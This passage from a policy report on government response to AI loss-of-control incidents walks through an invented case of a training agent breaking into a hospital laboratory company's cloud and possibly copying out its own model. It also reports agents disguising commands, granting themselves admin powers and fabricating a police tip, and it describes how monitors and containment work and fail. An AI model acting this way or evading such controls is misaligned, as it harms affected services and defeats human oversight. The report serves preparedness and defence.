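| Counts under no-regret | Yes | Yes |
| Counts under insurance, if S = 2 | Yes | No |

Small changes to the story alter the result. If officials did not know which machines held the copy and had to shut down a whole data centre that hospitals relied on, the externalities score might rise to 3, and containment would drop out of the no-regret count but stay in the insurance count. If they acted on Monday, cutting off machines at home might achieve almost nothing, and containment would count under neither rule. A rater who believed the provider would disconnect the customer after a phone call might say a legal power was unnecessary. Mengesha and colleagues therefore ask raters to write down their assumptions and reasons before scoring.

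### What the pilot found

The team tried the method on 13 of its 65 capabilities. Coordination capabilities, led by mobilising institutions and joint international action, ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was a rule that counts a capability only when it changes the course of the crisis (E = 3) without severe side effects. Under that rule, containing an AI system's deployment qualified most often, in 32 per cent of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent, or about one scenario in the whole library.

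If the pattern held in a larger study, a government could start on coordination before settling how likely a catastrophe is or how much risk to accept. Mengesha and colleagues suggest starting cheaply, by assigning a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking which contacts already exist with AI companies, vendors and allied regulators. The pattern is hardly surprising, because coordination is useful in nearly any emergency and seldom does harm, so a rule that counts scenarios will favour it.

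Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, whereas the biological scenarios needed few. A government that had 11 of the 12 might still fail. If, for illustration, each of the 12 had a 90 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would work is about 28 per cent. The team also judged that governments could improvise less of what they needed for loss of control. The shortfall was 62 per cent there, against 38 per cent for biology and 36 per cent for cyber, where existing institutions can meet more of the need.

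These findings rest on very few judgements. The authors did the rating themselves, and no capability had more than two ratings. Only seven scenarios counted as existential, and the team had not yet coded severity for the cyber scenarios. The authors acknowledge that effectiveness scores are informed guesses where no state has ever acted, and they treat the ranking as tentative. A full study would need thousands of judgements by outside experts.

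The rules also give every scenario the same weight, so a class with more scenarios has more influence on the result, much as terrorism did on the American list. Adding raters would not fix this. Planners could weight the scenarios by likelihood, but they would then need the likelihood estimates that the method was meant to avoid.

### How severe a loss of control to plan for

Mengesha and colleagues' grid gives little indication of which loss-of-control scenarios people have worked out in detail. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, searched 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies and found 40 such scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction. The others included two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure, a war and a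 cybersecurity incident.

Stix and colleagues used the estimates to separate three degrees of loss of control. A deviation causes some harm, below about 1.4 billion dollars, but is easy to contain. That threshold is the one billion dollars that a 2011 US national risk assessment set for a cyberattack on data, adjusted for inflation. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. Eight of the 12 concrete scenarios were bounded and four were strict. In one bounded scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports until people take the machines offline.

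The intrusions of 2026 would probably count as deviations on this scale. A government's plan is mostly for the bounded range, where the damage is too great for one company to handle but responders can still stop it. No plan can help with recovery after extinction, but one could help earlier, because Stix and colleagues think an event could plausibly cascade from one degree to the next. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the work, recommends different legal duties and responses for each degree, so that governments neither overreact to small failures nor underprepare for large ones.

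Some caution is needed with the numbers because Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate to measure both severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Their graph therefore doesn't distinguish a costly event that ends in an hour from an equally costly one that nobody can stop, which is the distinction emergency planners most need. The researchers also left out gradual human disempowerment because its outcome is so uncertain. The 12 scenarios are ones that writers chose to describe in detail, which may have little to do with how likely they are.

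### Does planning for everything prepare for nothing?

A sceptical official might object that a government that plans for dozens of scenarios will be ready for none of them. Testing 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios means assessing 1,820 pairs. Mengesha and colleagues themselves expect a broad set of scenarios to call for far more capabilities than governments can afford. A large table of ratings could also become what Clarke calls a fantasy document, because it can make a government look ready even if nobody has trained for anything in it.

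This is a good argument against writing a separate plan for each scenario, but a weaker one against using many scenarios to choose a few abilities, which is the purpose of the table. Britain's experience with influenza shows that planners who concentrate on only one scenario can be unready for a similar one.

General abilities will not be enough on their own, though. In the worked example, a government could have an excellent lead authority and still have no lawful way to disconnect the machines on Sunday night. The older NSRA guidance addresses this problem by having officials make specific plans for the most serious risks and rely on generic planning for those of limited or moderate impact, which tend to share consequences.

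It would make sense to divide AI planning in a similar way. A government could use one set of arrangements for alerts, leadership and public information in every AI incident, and write detailed plans only where those arrangements would clearly fall short. Plans for attacks that people carry out with AI can build on existing plans for cyber and biological attacks. The strongest case for a separate plan is a model running outside its developer's control. In the pilot, the only capabilities needed solely in existential scenarios were those for containing compute, models, deployment and infrastructure, and a government would struggle to improvise these. The pilot is weak evidence for that choice, but the worked example also supports it and does not rely on the pilot's scores. An official who considers such an escape practically impossible would still spend the money elsewhere, and Mengesha and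 colleagues' table could not settle that disagreement because it leaves out likelihood.

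## What would a response plan contain?

A response plan for an AI incident sets out how responders will detect the problem, confirm that it is real, grade its severity and alert whoever needs to know. It then covers how they will contain the problem, preserve the evidence, restore normal service and work out what went wrong. Security teams already follow much the same sequence after a cyberattack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published guidance on incident response since 1991, as Nelson recounts in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026), and last revised its main guide in 2025.

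NIST wrote that guide for cybersecurity incidents, in which somebody attacks a computer system. Robert Saul, who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argues that every phase of the work needs rethinking even when an AI system is the target, according to his abstract for NIST's May workshop on AI incidents (NIST, 2026). Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026), presented at the workshop, describes NIST's proposal to separate incidents in which AI is the object, such as the theft of a model, from those in which it is the subject, such as an agent's malfunction or a criminal's misuse of a chatbot. Participants warned that agent failures might unfold faster than people can react. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST's report on the workshop concluded that the traditional cycle "may fracture or be incomplete" when responders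 apply it to AI.

### Two documents to build on

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published in July 2025 by the American research organisation RAND, examines gaps in detection, escalation and containment, and makes recommendations to governments and developers on each. It defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Responders can apply this definition more easily in an emergency than the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because they don't have to know whether they could ever regain control.

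The other document is American guidance for the companies. On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order has told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence", so the term does not indicate how capable the systems are. The guidance contains ten practices in five stages, according to the National Law Review.

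| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical controls in place. 2. Get staff and the organisation ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test the monitors and protect them from the agents. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit or shut down the unwanted activity. |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. |
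| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information with the public. |

The agencies advise developers to design controls on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". An agent should have only the access its task requires and, where possible, work on machines the operator discards afterwards. Senior leaders should let a training run start only if they are satisfied with the risk, although one risk assessment can cover several runs.

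### What counts as a control incident

The agencies define a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Unwritten limits also count if they define the task or keep it under human oversight. An agent can cause a control incident by breaking into a computer, making an unauthorised payment or moving machinery without authorisation. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

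An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. If an attacker hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys it (a prompt injection), the agencies treat the agent's action as instructed. They apply the same rule to a model that somebody has deliberately built with a backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour.

The cause of an incident affects how responders should handle it. After a prompt injection, they can look for the attacker and block the route the command came through. If an agent breaks into a company unprompted, the fault lies in the model, its training or its task, and other agents running on the same model may do the same thing. The agents that probed Epoch AI's website in October probably meet the agencies' test for uninstructed action, because nobody had told them to attack anything.

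Responders often won't know the cause of an incident in the first few hours. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga calls the exclusion of prompt injections and backdoors a blind spot. A government could avoid this problem by taking the same first steps whatever the cause and leaving the classification to investigators. An attack that people carry out with AI is not a control incident either, because somebody instructed the agent.

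### Detecting and confirming an incident

The following incident is invented. A developer is training an agent to complete long data-processing tasks with little supervision. At 02:10 on a Tuesday the agent, looking for more computing power, starts trying every access key it can find in its test environment. An engineer left one of them there by mistake, and it opens the cloud account of a company that runs laboratory systems for 30 hospitals. The agent begins running its jobs on the company's machines. Another key is a decoy that no legitimate task requires. When the agent tries it at 02:24, an alert goes to the developer's on-call engineer.

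Security specialists call such decoys canaries, and the agencies recommend them for catching agents that have gone beyond their intended bounds. The operator must first set those bounds for each agent. In a typical cyberattack the defender watches for an outsider trying to get in, but this developer has to notice when an agent uses the access it was given for something else. The agencies therefore recommend monitoring the model itself, the software around it, the machine and the network, with monitors that the agent cannot reach. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's workshop said conventional tools may miss a change in a model's behaviour altogether.

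Somani and colleagues also consider warnings that come before any incident. Researchers have found signs in advanced models of abilities that could undermine human control, including deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication (copying themselves without human help). A government could use these signs to decide which developers to be in contact with before an incident. But the signs are hard to use as an alarm, because there is no clear consensus on which abilities could lead to loss of control, and a model may behave differently in tests than in use. If someone has downloaded and altered an open-weight model, there may be nobody monitoring it.

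The engineer opens the alert at 02:31. She has to find out whether the agent did something its task did not call for, whereas in an ordinary intrusion she would only have to establish that a stranger was in the system. She therefore needs the wording of the task, the agent's permissions and a record of its connections. She can't rely on the agent's account, since OpenAI's agents disguised some of their commands in July. The agencies recommend that people verify the key facts and cross-check them with AI models from a different family. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* reports that they also advise operators to use several monitoring models, ideally from different families. An agent's output could contain text designed to exploit the model that monitors it.

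At 02:52, the engineer still can't show that the alert is false, so she pauses the run, two minutes before the half-hour limit that OpenAI now sets for its own staff. At 03:20, network records that the agent could not alter confirm that the agent reached the laboratory company, and a colleague calls the company's night line.

### Grading severity

Someone now has to decide how serious the incident is. The agencies recommend that organisations use severity scores, and Clubic reports that severity should also help decide whether similar agents stop work. But Somani and colleagues found that developers had not agreed on a consistent approach to escalating risks, and that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, so a government plan would have to set them. The scale below is an illustration and doesn't come from either document.

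| Level | What responders know | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent broke its limits but stayed on the operator's machines, and the operator can stop it | The operator |
| 2 | The agent reached another organisation, but the operator can still stop it | The operator and the affected organisation, with notice to the government |
| 3 | The agent or a copy of it may be running where the operator cannot stop it, or an essential service is failing | The government's lead authority directs the response |
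| 4 | Responders have tried to stop the agent and failed, or several essential services are failing | Ministers, and foreign governments if necessary |

The levels depend mainly on who can still stop the agent. Stix and colleagues based their three degrees of loss of control on damage, a more familiar measure, but there may be very little damage in the first hours of an incident. Services Australia, for example, gave the Medicare breach a low rating that matched the damage but did not reflect who could stop the agent.

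Grading by control would produce false alarms, because responders would often fear that a copy existed when none did. False alarms are tolerable if the grade decides only who joins the telephone call, but would be much less so if level 3 automatically triggered drastic measures, such as disconnecting a data centre.

Responders should also expect to revise their first grade. At 03:35 the developer puts the incident at level 2. At 04:15 its analysts discover that the agent sent out a file large enough to hold a copy of the model. The developer raises the grade to level 3, because pausing the training run would not stop a copy running on the laboratory company's machines.

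### Escalating to the government

At 04:25 the developer calls the government's duty officer. The caller should be able to say in a minute or two what the agent did, whom it affected, whether the developer can stop it and what the developer doesn't yet know. A form that demanded a full explanation would delay the call, because nobody would have one yet.

Somani and colleagues want developers to write clear escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly. They recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting and create channels and legal protection for employees who want to disclose a danger. Such a channel could have helped the alarmed staff in Wasil and colleagues' first scenario, who did not know whom in government to call.

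Legal deadlines are no substitute for these arrangements. A US Senate bill would give the Pentagon's big AI suppliers 72 hours to report a security incident, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. In the invented case, that would allow the developer to wait until early Friday. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguishes reporting from response. Reporting usually runs one way, from a company to an authority after an incident, while response requires information to flow in both directions during the incident. The Forum warns policymakers not to assume that a duty to report can replace the capability to respond. It represents leading AI developers, which have an interest in light reporting rules, but the Medicare breach supports this warning, since a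 stricter deadline would not have made anyone at Services Australia read OpenAI's email sooner.

By 04:50 the duty officer has the developer, the laboratory company and the health ministry on one call. The developer knows what its agent can do, the laboratory company knows what is on its machines, and only the ministry can find out which hospitals could manage for a day without computerised test results. In an ordinary cyberattack the laboratory company might have handled the technical work with its own security contractor, but no contractor could tell it whether the file contained a working model.

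### Preserving evidence while containing the agent

The laboratory company has only a few minutes to both preserve evidence and contain the agent. If it switches off the affected machine immediately, it loses whatever is in the machine's memory, which may include the only proof that a copy was running. But if it waits too long, the agent may spread. At 05:10 the company starts copying the memory and the disk, and at 05:20 it disconnects the machine.

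Preserving evidence is unusually important because investigators may not be able to reproduce the agent's behavior. Participants in NIST's workshop noted that AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions. The agencies therefore advise operators to keep the model's weights, the intermediate versions saved during training, the test environment and tamper-resistant logs, as far as an investigation needs them. The advice also covers records of actions that the agent attempted but the system rejected, which can show what the agent was trying to do.

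Some of the best evidence may be held by the victim. The Mitiga executive notes that the agencies' monitoring list omits the permissions through which an agent acts in other people's systems. The receiving system's records are useful because the agent did not write them, provided the organisation keeps them for long enough. According to TechRadar, Anthropic has said that a fabricated tip one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police in July went undetected for 72 days. An organisation that deleted its access logs after a month would have had none left from the incident to examine. But complete records may contain sensitive information, in this case about patients. Participants in the workshop recognised this tension, and the National Law Review advises companies to reconcile evidence rules with privacy obligations before an incident.

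At 05:50, three hours after the developer paused the run, the agent's jobs start again on another of the laboratory company's machines. Nobody on the call can tell whether a copy of the model is running or the agent left behind a simple script that restarts its jobs.

Participants in NIST's workshop had anticipated something like this. Isolating a single machine may not stop an agent that can use many tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov. The participants instead discussed limiting the agent's permissions by cancelling the keys and accounts it could use, wherever it was running. The agencies also advise operators to shut down the affected runs automatically, pause similar agents and remove anything that would let an agent regain access. They also recommend a shutdown policy for monitor failures, since an operator cannot tell whether an unmonitored agent is behaving properly.

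At 06:30 the laboratory company cancels every key in the account. This stops the jobs but also cuts off the hospitals, so laboratory staff begin telephoning urgent results to the wards. If the company had known exactly which keys the agent held, it could have left the hospitals connected. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns in its approach to incident response that responders who can't grasp the scope of an incident may suspend an entire system unnecessarily.

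Somani and colleagues ask developers to prepare rapid, flexible containment measures. They concede that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. The remaining options would then be much cruder, such as shutting down whole networks.

### Recovery and the decision to restart

By 11:00, analysts have established that the file was an incomplete copy that could not run, and that a script had restarted the jobs. The duty officer lowers the incident to level 2. The laboratory company rebuilds its machines from clean backups and reconnects the hospitals at 16:00. On Wednesday, investigators review everything the agent had read, find no planted command, and classify the event as a control incident.

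The developer still has to decide when to resume training. After an ordinary cyberattack, a company rebuilds its systems and closes the security gap the attacker used. A developer that does only this restarts the same agent, which may look for another gap, as OpenAI's agents did in July after the company repaired its package store.

This supports the agencies' advice to verify containment before any restart. The operator should check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work, and that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions against them. In the invented case, the developer does this on the following Monday. The decoy raises an alert within seconds, but the network still lets the connection through, and engineers need three more days to fix it. Training resumes on Thursday, nine days after the incident.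 A successful replay would show only that the controls block the route the agent took last time, so the developer should have people and AI systems look for other routes before restarting.

The agencies add a precaution called "training-safe recovery", which has no close equivalent in ordinary cybersecurity. Recovery procedures should neither reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score, so if the break-in helped the agent finish its task faster, continuing to train on the record of the incident could teach the model to break in again. Punishing the model whenever a monitor catches it could teach it to avoid the monitor.

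A weakness in the advice is that the operator's senior leaders, for whom each idle day is expensive, approve the restart. The agencies do recommend working with independent external auditors. They also ask the operator to document its decision and the remaining risk it has accepted, which would at least give a later investigator a record to examine.

### Reviewing the incident

Under the guidance, the operator writes an after-action report and shares the lessons with model developers, evaluators and infrastructure providers. If it reports voluntarily to the government, it should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it compromised. The agencies also want to hear about near-misses, which are valuable because serious incidents are still few. If someone had found and removed the stray key on Monday afternoon, the developer could have learned much of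 the same lesson without 30 hospitals being affected.

However, the operator would largely be reviewing its own conduct. Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill in September that would create a five-member federal board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI, ExecutiveGov reports. The board would have no regulatory powers, but in the invented case it could still ask a question the developer might prefer to leave out of its own report, such as why nobody had removed the key before the run began.

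### What the guidance leaves to governments

The October guidance gives a developer's engineers a good deal of help but a government duty officer very little. It is voluntary, and CISA says it is aimed at organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. Companies that deploy agents may also find it useful. The National Law Review predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, and that the definitions will appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. Even if every developer followed the guidance, it would cover only the developer's side of the emergency.

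They would not tell the laboratory company what to do after the call at 03:20. The Mitiga executive estimates that about half of the roughly 30 cases that four laboratories disclosed between July and October reached an outside party, and says that none of those organisations was training or testing an agent when it was affected. Mitiga sells security services to potential victims, so it has a commercial interest in the complaint. The guidance advises developers to notify such organisations and share timelines and transcripts with their responders, but it does not give the victims a plan to follow.

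Developers can report control incidents to CAISSI, the NIST centre that tests advanced AI, and to the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, but directing a response is a much bigger job than receiving a report. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre will be industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and collaborative research, a role that does not imply round-the-clock cover for emergencies. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to the technical capabilities of incident response teams, including their "fly-away kits", the portable equipment that a team takes to the scene. NIST also plans to update its main guide for cyber incidents involving AI and is considering a second part on misuse and malfunction, but NIST's road map sets no deadlines, according to MeriTalk.

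Somani and colleagues fill some of these gaps. They want governments to work with developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and to improve information sharing, including tracking computing resources. They also recommend stronger protection for model weights and closer coordination between departments, AI safety institutes and other countries.

A response plan would need to give the duty officer night phone numbers for the main developers and cloud companies, and access to specialists who can judge whether a file holds a working model. It would also have to settle who decides when the health ministry wants the hospitals connected and the developer wants every key cancelled. In the invented incident, the laboratory company cancelled its keys voluntarily. If it had refused, the duty officer would have needed legal authority to overrule it and enough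 understanding of the hospitals to judge whether that was wise.

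## How would a government find out that an incident is under way?

In the invented incident, the duty officer learned about the agent only because the developer telephoned. The developer had the alert, the network records and the wording of the agent's task, and the laboratory company had noticed nothing. A government can see a flood or a power cut for itself, but an agent that has broken its limits may give outsiders no sign for weeks, as in the Medicare case, where OpenAI's notice came 84 days after the breach. A response plan can't start until someone who has seen the evidence reports it, so legislators have begun to require developers to report incidents.

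### Reporting duties compared

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's similar Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026. It aligns some key definitions with California's, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. That deadline was among the most contentious points in the negotiations, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI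 Safety Law*.

The EU AI Act similarly requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, specifies how many days they have to report.

No US federal statute requires frontier developers in general to report AI incidents, although a federal task force is working on mandatory reporting. Two House bills from July 2026 would require such reports. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would direct them to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), would direct them to the Department of Homeland Security. New York's penalties in the table come from Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law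 Section 1427*.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control, or unauthorised access to model weights, that causes death or injury; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
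| New York, RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, with some key definitions aligned with California's | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for 24-hour reports, as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying out its own weights | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million,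 whichever is higher | Duty: 2 August 2025. Fines: 2 August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | As in California, but loss of control and access to weights count even if nobody is hurt | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; for 24-hour reports, a law enforcement agency | $1 million per violation per day | No |
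| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A covered incident outside structured testing, in a system offered to others | 15 days | Department of Homeland Security | $2 million a day | No |

Both state laws require every frontier developer to report incidents but penalise only large developers for failing to do so. California's threshold is 500 million dollars in annual revenue, and for a company just above it, the maximum penalty is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

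### An injury before a report

The events that trigger a report matter more than the deadline. In California, a developer must report a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model copied itself to rented machines and nobody was hurt, its developer would not have to report it on either ground.

The 24-hour rule has the same flaw. It covers critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but an event usually qualifies as a critical safety incident only after somebody has been harmed. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Lawyers could argue either way about whether the commands that OpenAI's agents disguised in July met this standard.

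The FRONTIER Act would remove the injury requirement for loss of control and for stolen weights, but it does not define loss of control. Under the strict definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no known incident of 2026 would qualify, while Somani and colleagues' broader definition might well cover several. A developer that preferred not to report would have a reason to choose the strict definition.

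The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a structured test of an unreleased model, and that the bill covers neither structured tests nor unreleased models.

Neither state's reporting rules require a developer to warn a foreign government or the organisation its agent has broken into. Under either set of rules, Australia would have had to rely on OpenAI to warn it voluntarily.

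### Reporting near-misses

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a three-phase duty that would begin before anyone is hurt. Ortega, who works at Apollo Research, modelled it on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and biology laboratories.

In the preparatory phase, before a frontier system's public release, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in that document. Suppose a developer has claimed that its model cannot help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure, and then finds the model coaching a user through an attack on an electricity substation. The developer must report this even if there is no power outage.

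In the rapid response phase, the developer notifies a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident, through a telephone line or mailbox monitored around the clock. The agency coordinates containment if necessary.

In the last phase, "hardening defenses", the agency can investigate the cause, with access to the developer's documents and the system itself, and can order every relevant developer to make improvements. In Ortega's worked example, a developer finds that somebody has used its model to prepare deceptive emails to electricity grid employees. Six hours later it calls the agency, which warns the grid. The agency starts investigating the cause 20 days after the call. It discovers a new way around the model's safeguards and requires developers to test for it before releasing further systems.

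Existing laws mainly cover the notification part of the second phase. SB 53 makes large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework resembles a national security case, but developers do not have to report an event just because it contradicts the framework. California's emergency office must review developers' reports and may pass them to the federal government, but SB 53 gives the office no role in containment and no power to inspect a model or order a repair. The EU comes closer to the third phase, because its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and require corrective measures. The FRONTIER Act would leave much of this work to licensed private organisations, which would assess the very largest developers and recommend corrections.

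Near-miss reporting has a good record in the industries that Ortega studied. In 2024 the operator of a nuclear plant in Connecticut reported that a secondary containment facility had been out of action for eight hours, even though nothing suggested that the reactor core would melt. Ortega also argues that his test is easier to apply than the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. An engineer on call at night may not know what is plausible at a water treatment plant.

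Ortega's own test is less clear than he suggests. It gives developers a reason to make few claims, since fewer claims mean fewer reportable events. To address this, Ortega proposes that officials review each case and insist on broad claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But an engineer would then have to judge what weakens a claim about "unacceptable" risk, which is not much easier than judging what is plausible. The regime also covers only publicly deployed systems, so it would have missed the attack on Hugging Face. Ortega says developers could write such cases for internal use too, and the experience of 2026 suggests that they should.

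### Would federal law override the states?

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. The clause appears to cover existing laws despite the word "new", since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of its targets.

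The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says a uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. The sponsors' earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state rules on AI model development for three years. It drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). LawAI praised the draft as the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but said it should not pass without narrower preemption (overriding of state law) and somewhat stronger federal powers.

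Congress could give developers a single incident-reporting form without overriding state reporting laws, so the patchwork of state rules is a weak argument for overriding them. California and New York both let their agencies designate a federal rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and a developer that follows the designated rule then satisfies the state's too. New York additionally requires only a copy of each report.

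A better argument for the bill is that it would require reports on a wider range of incidents than California's law does, so governments would hear about more of them, including some that had hurt nobody. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports, but California's emergency managers, who would have to act on them, would no longer get them directly.

The bill as introduced might also leave developers with no state duty to report and nowhere to send a 72-hour report for up to six months. It gives the Under Secretary 180 days to set up the reporting channel but does not delay its override of state law. Until the channel opens, only the 24-hour duty to tell the police would apply.

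On 19 November, Trahan published a revised summary of a proposal that would keep the more protective state laws and override weaker ones, "to create a federal floor". A week later, no bill text had been published. Lieu, elected by House Democrats to their fourth-highest post, has said he would reject a bill that stops states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones. His co-sponsor Moran believes a separate reporting bill might attract more support from both parties, according to PYMNTS.

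### Three deadlines and a fast incident

Suppose the file in the invented incident had held a working copy of the model, the copy had spread, and the developer told the government only when the law required it. The table counts time from 04:15 on Tuesday, when analysts find the file. It uses invented details of the spread and assumes that the law covers the event.

| Rule | Latest time for the report | What the developer could report by then | What officials could still do |
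|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, but the developer telephones | Tuesday, 04:25 | A file that may hold a copy of the model has reached one outside company | Ask that company to disconnect a machine |
| 24 hours | Wednesday, 04:15 | The copy works and is running at six cloud providers in two countries | Call six providers and one foreign government |
| 72 hours | Friday, 04:15 | Copies are running at 40 or more providers, and the developer has lost track of some | Disconnect the copies they can find and warn essential services |
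| 15 days | Wednesday of the third week | A fairly complete account of the cause | Investigate and help with repairs |

The 15-day report would be by far the best written, but it would come too late to help with containment. Even the 24-hour report would arrive too late for the simplest remedy, though early enough for officials to call everybody involved. In California, the injury requirement could delay reporting further. If the first person harmed was a patient whose test result went missing on Thursday, the 15 days would start when the developer discovered that harm.

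The attack on Hugging Face shows the limits of reporting deadlines that run from discovery. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, but the attack had ended by 13 July. A 24-hour rule would have required a report by 21 July, a 72-hour rule by 23 July and a 15-day rule by 4 August. An early report would still have helped, because OpenAI did not finish containing its agents until 29 July. A duty to report near-misses could have helped more, because OpenAI's responders found on 4 July, a week before the break-in, that agents had given themselves administrator powers. Officials might not have acted on that news, however, since OpenAI itself believed it had repaired the flaw.

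### The case against short deadlines

The Frontier Model Forum advises policymakers against reporting deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. Hugging Face, for example, published wrong guesses about its attacker five days after the break-in, and officials who acted on them would have been looking for a culprit who did not exist.

The usual solution is to require a brief first report and then updates. American nuclear plants must notify their regulator within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, and then keep it informed during the event. California's form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the model was in internal use, so developers shouldn't need 15 days to complete it. A proposal made in California in November would set deadlines of 48 and 24 hours. Both states let developers amend a report later but don't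 require them to. The European code requires updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Short deadlines also produce false alarms. If a government office received 10,000 reports a year from developers, fewer than the number of security incidents under review in September, it would get about 27 a day, and its staff would probably stop reading them carefully. Requiring a "reasonable belief", as New York does, should screen out many false alarms. It also stops a developer from postponing the deadline by delaying a formal finding. Near-miss reporting increases the number of reports because it adds events that did no harm. A government could sensibly ask for near-misses in a monthly batch and reserve telephone reports for incidents that somebody may still need to stop.

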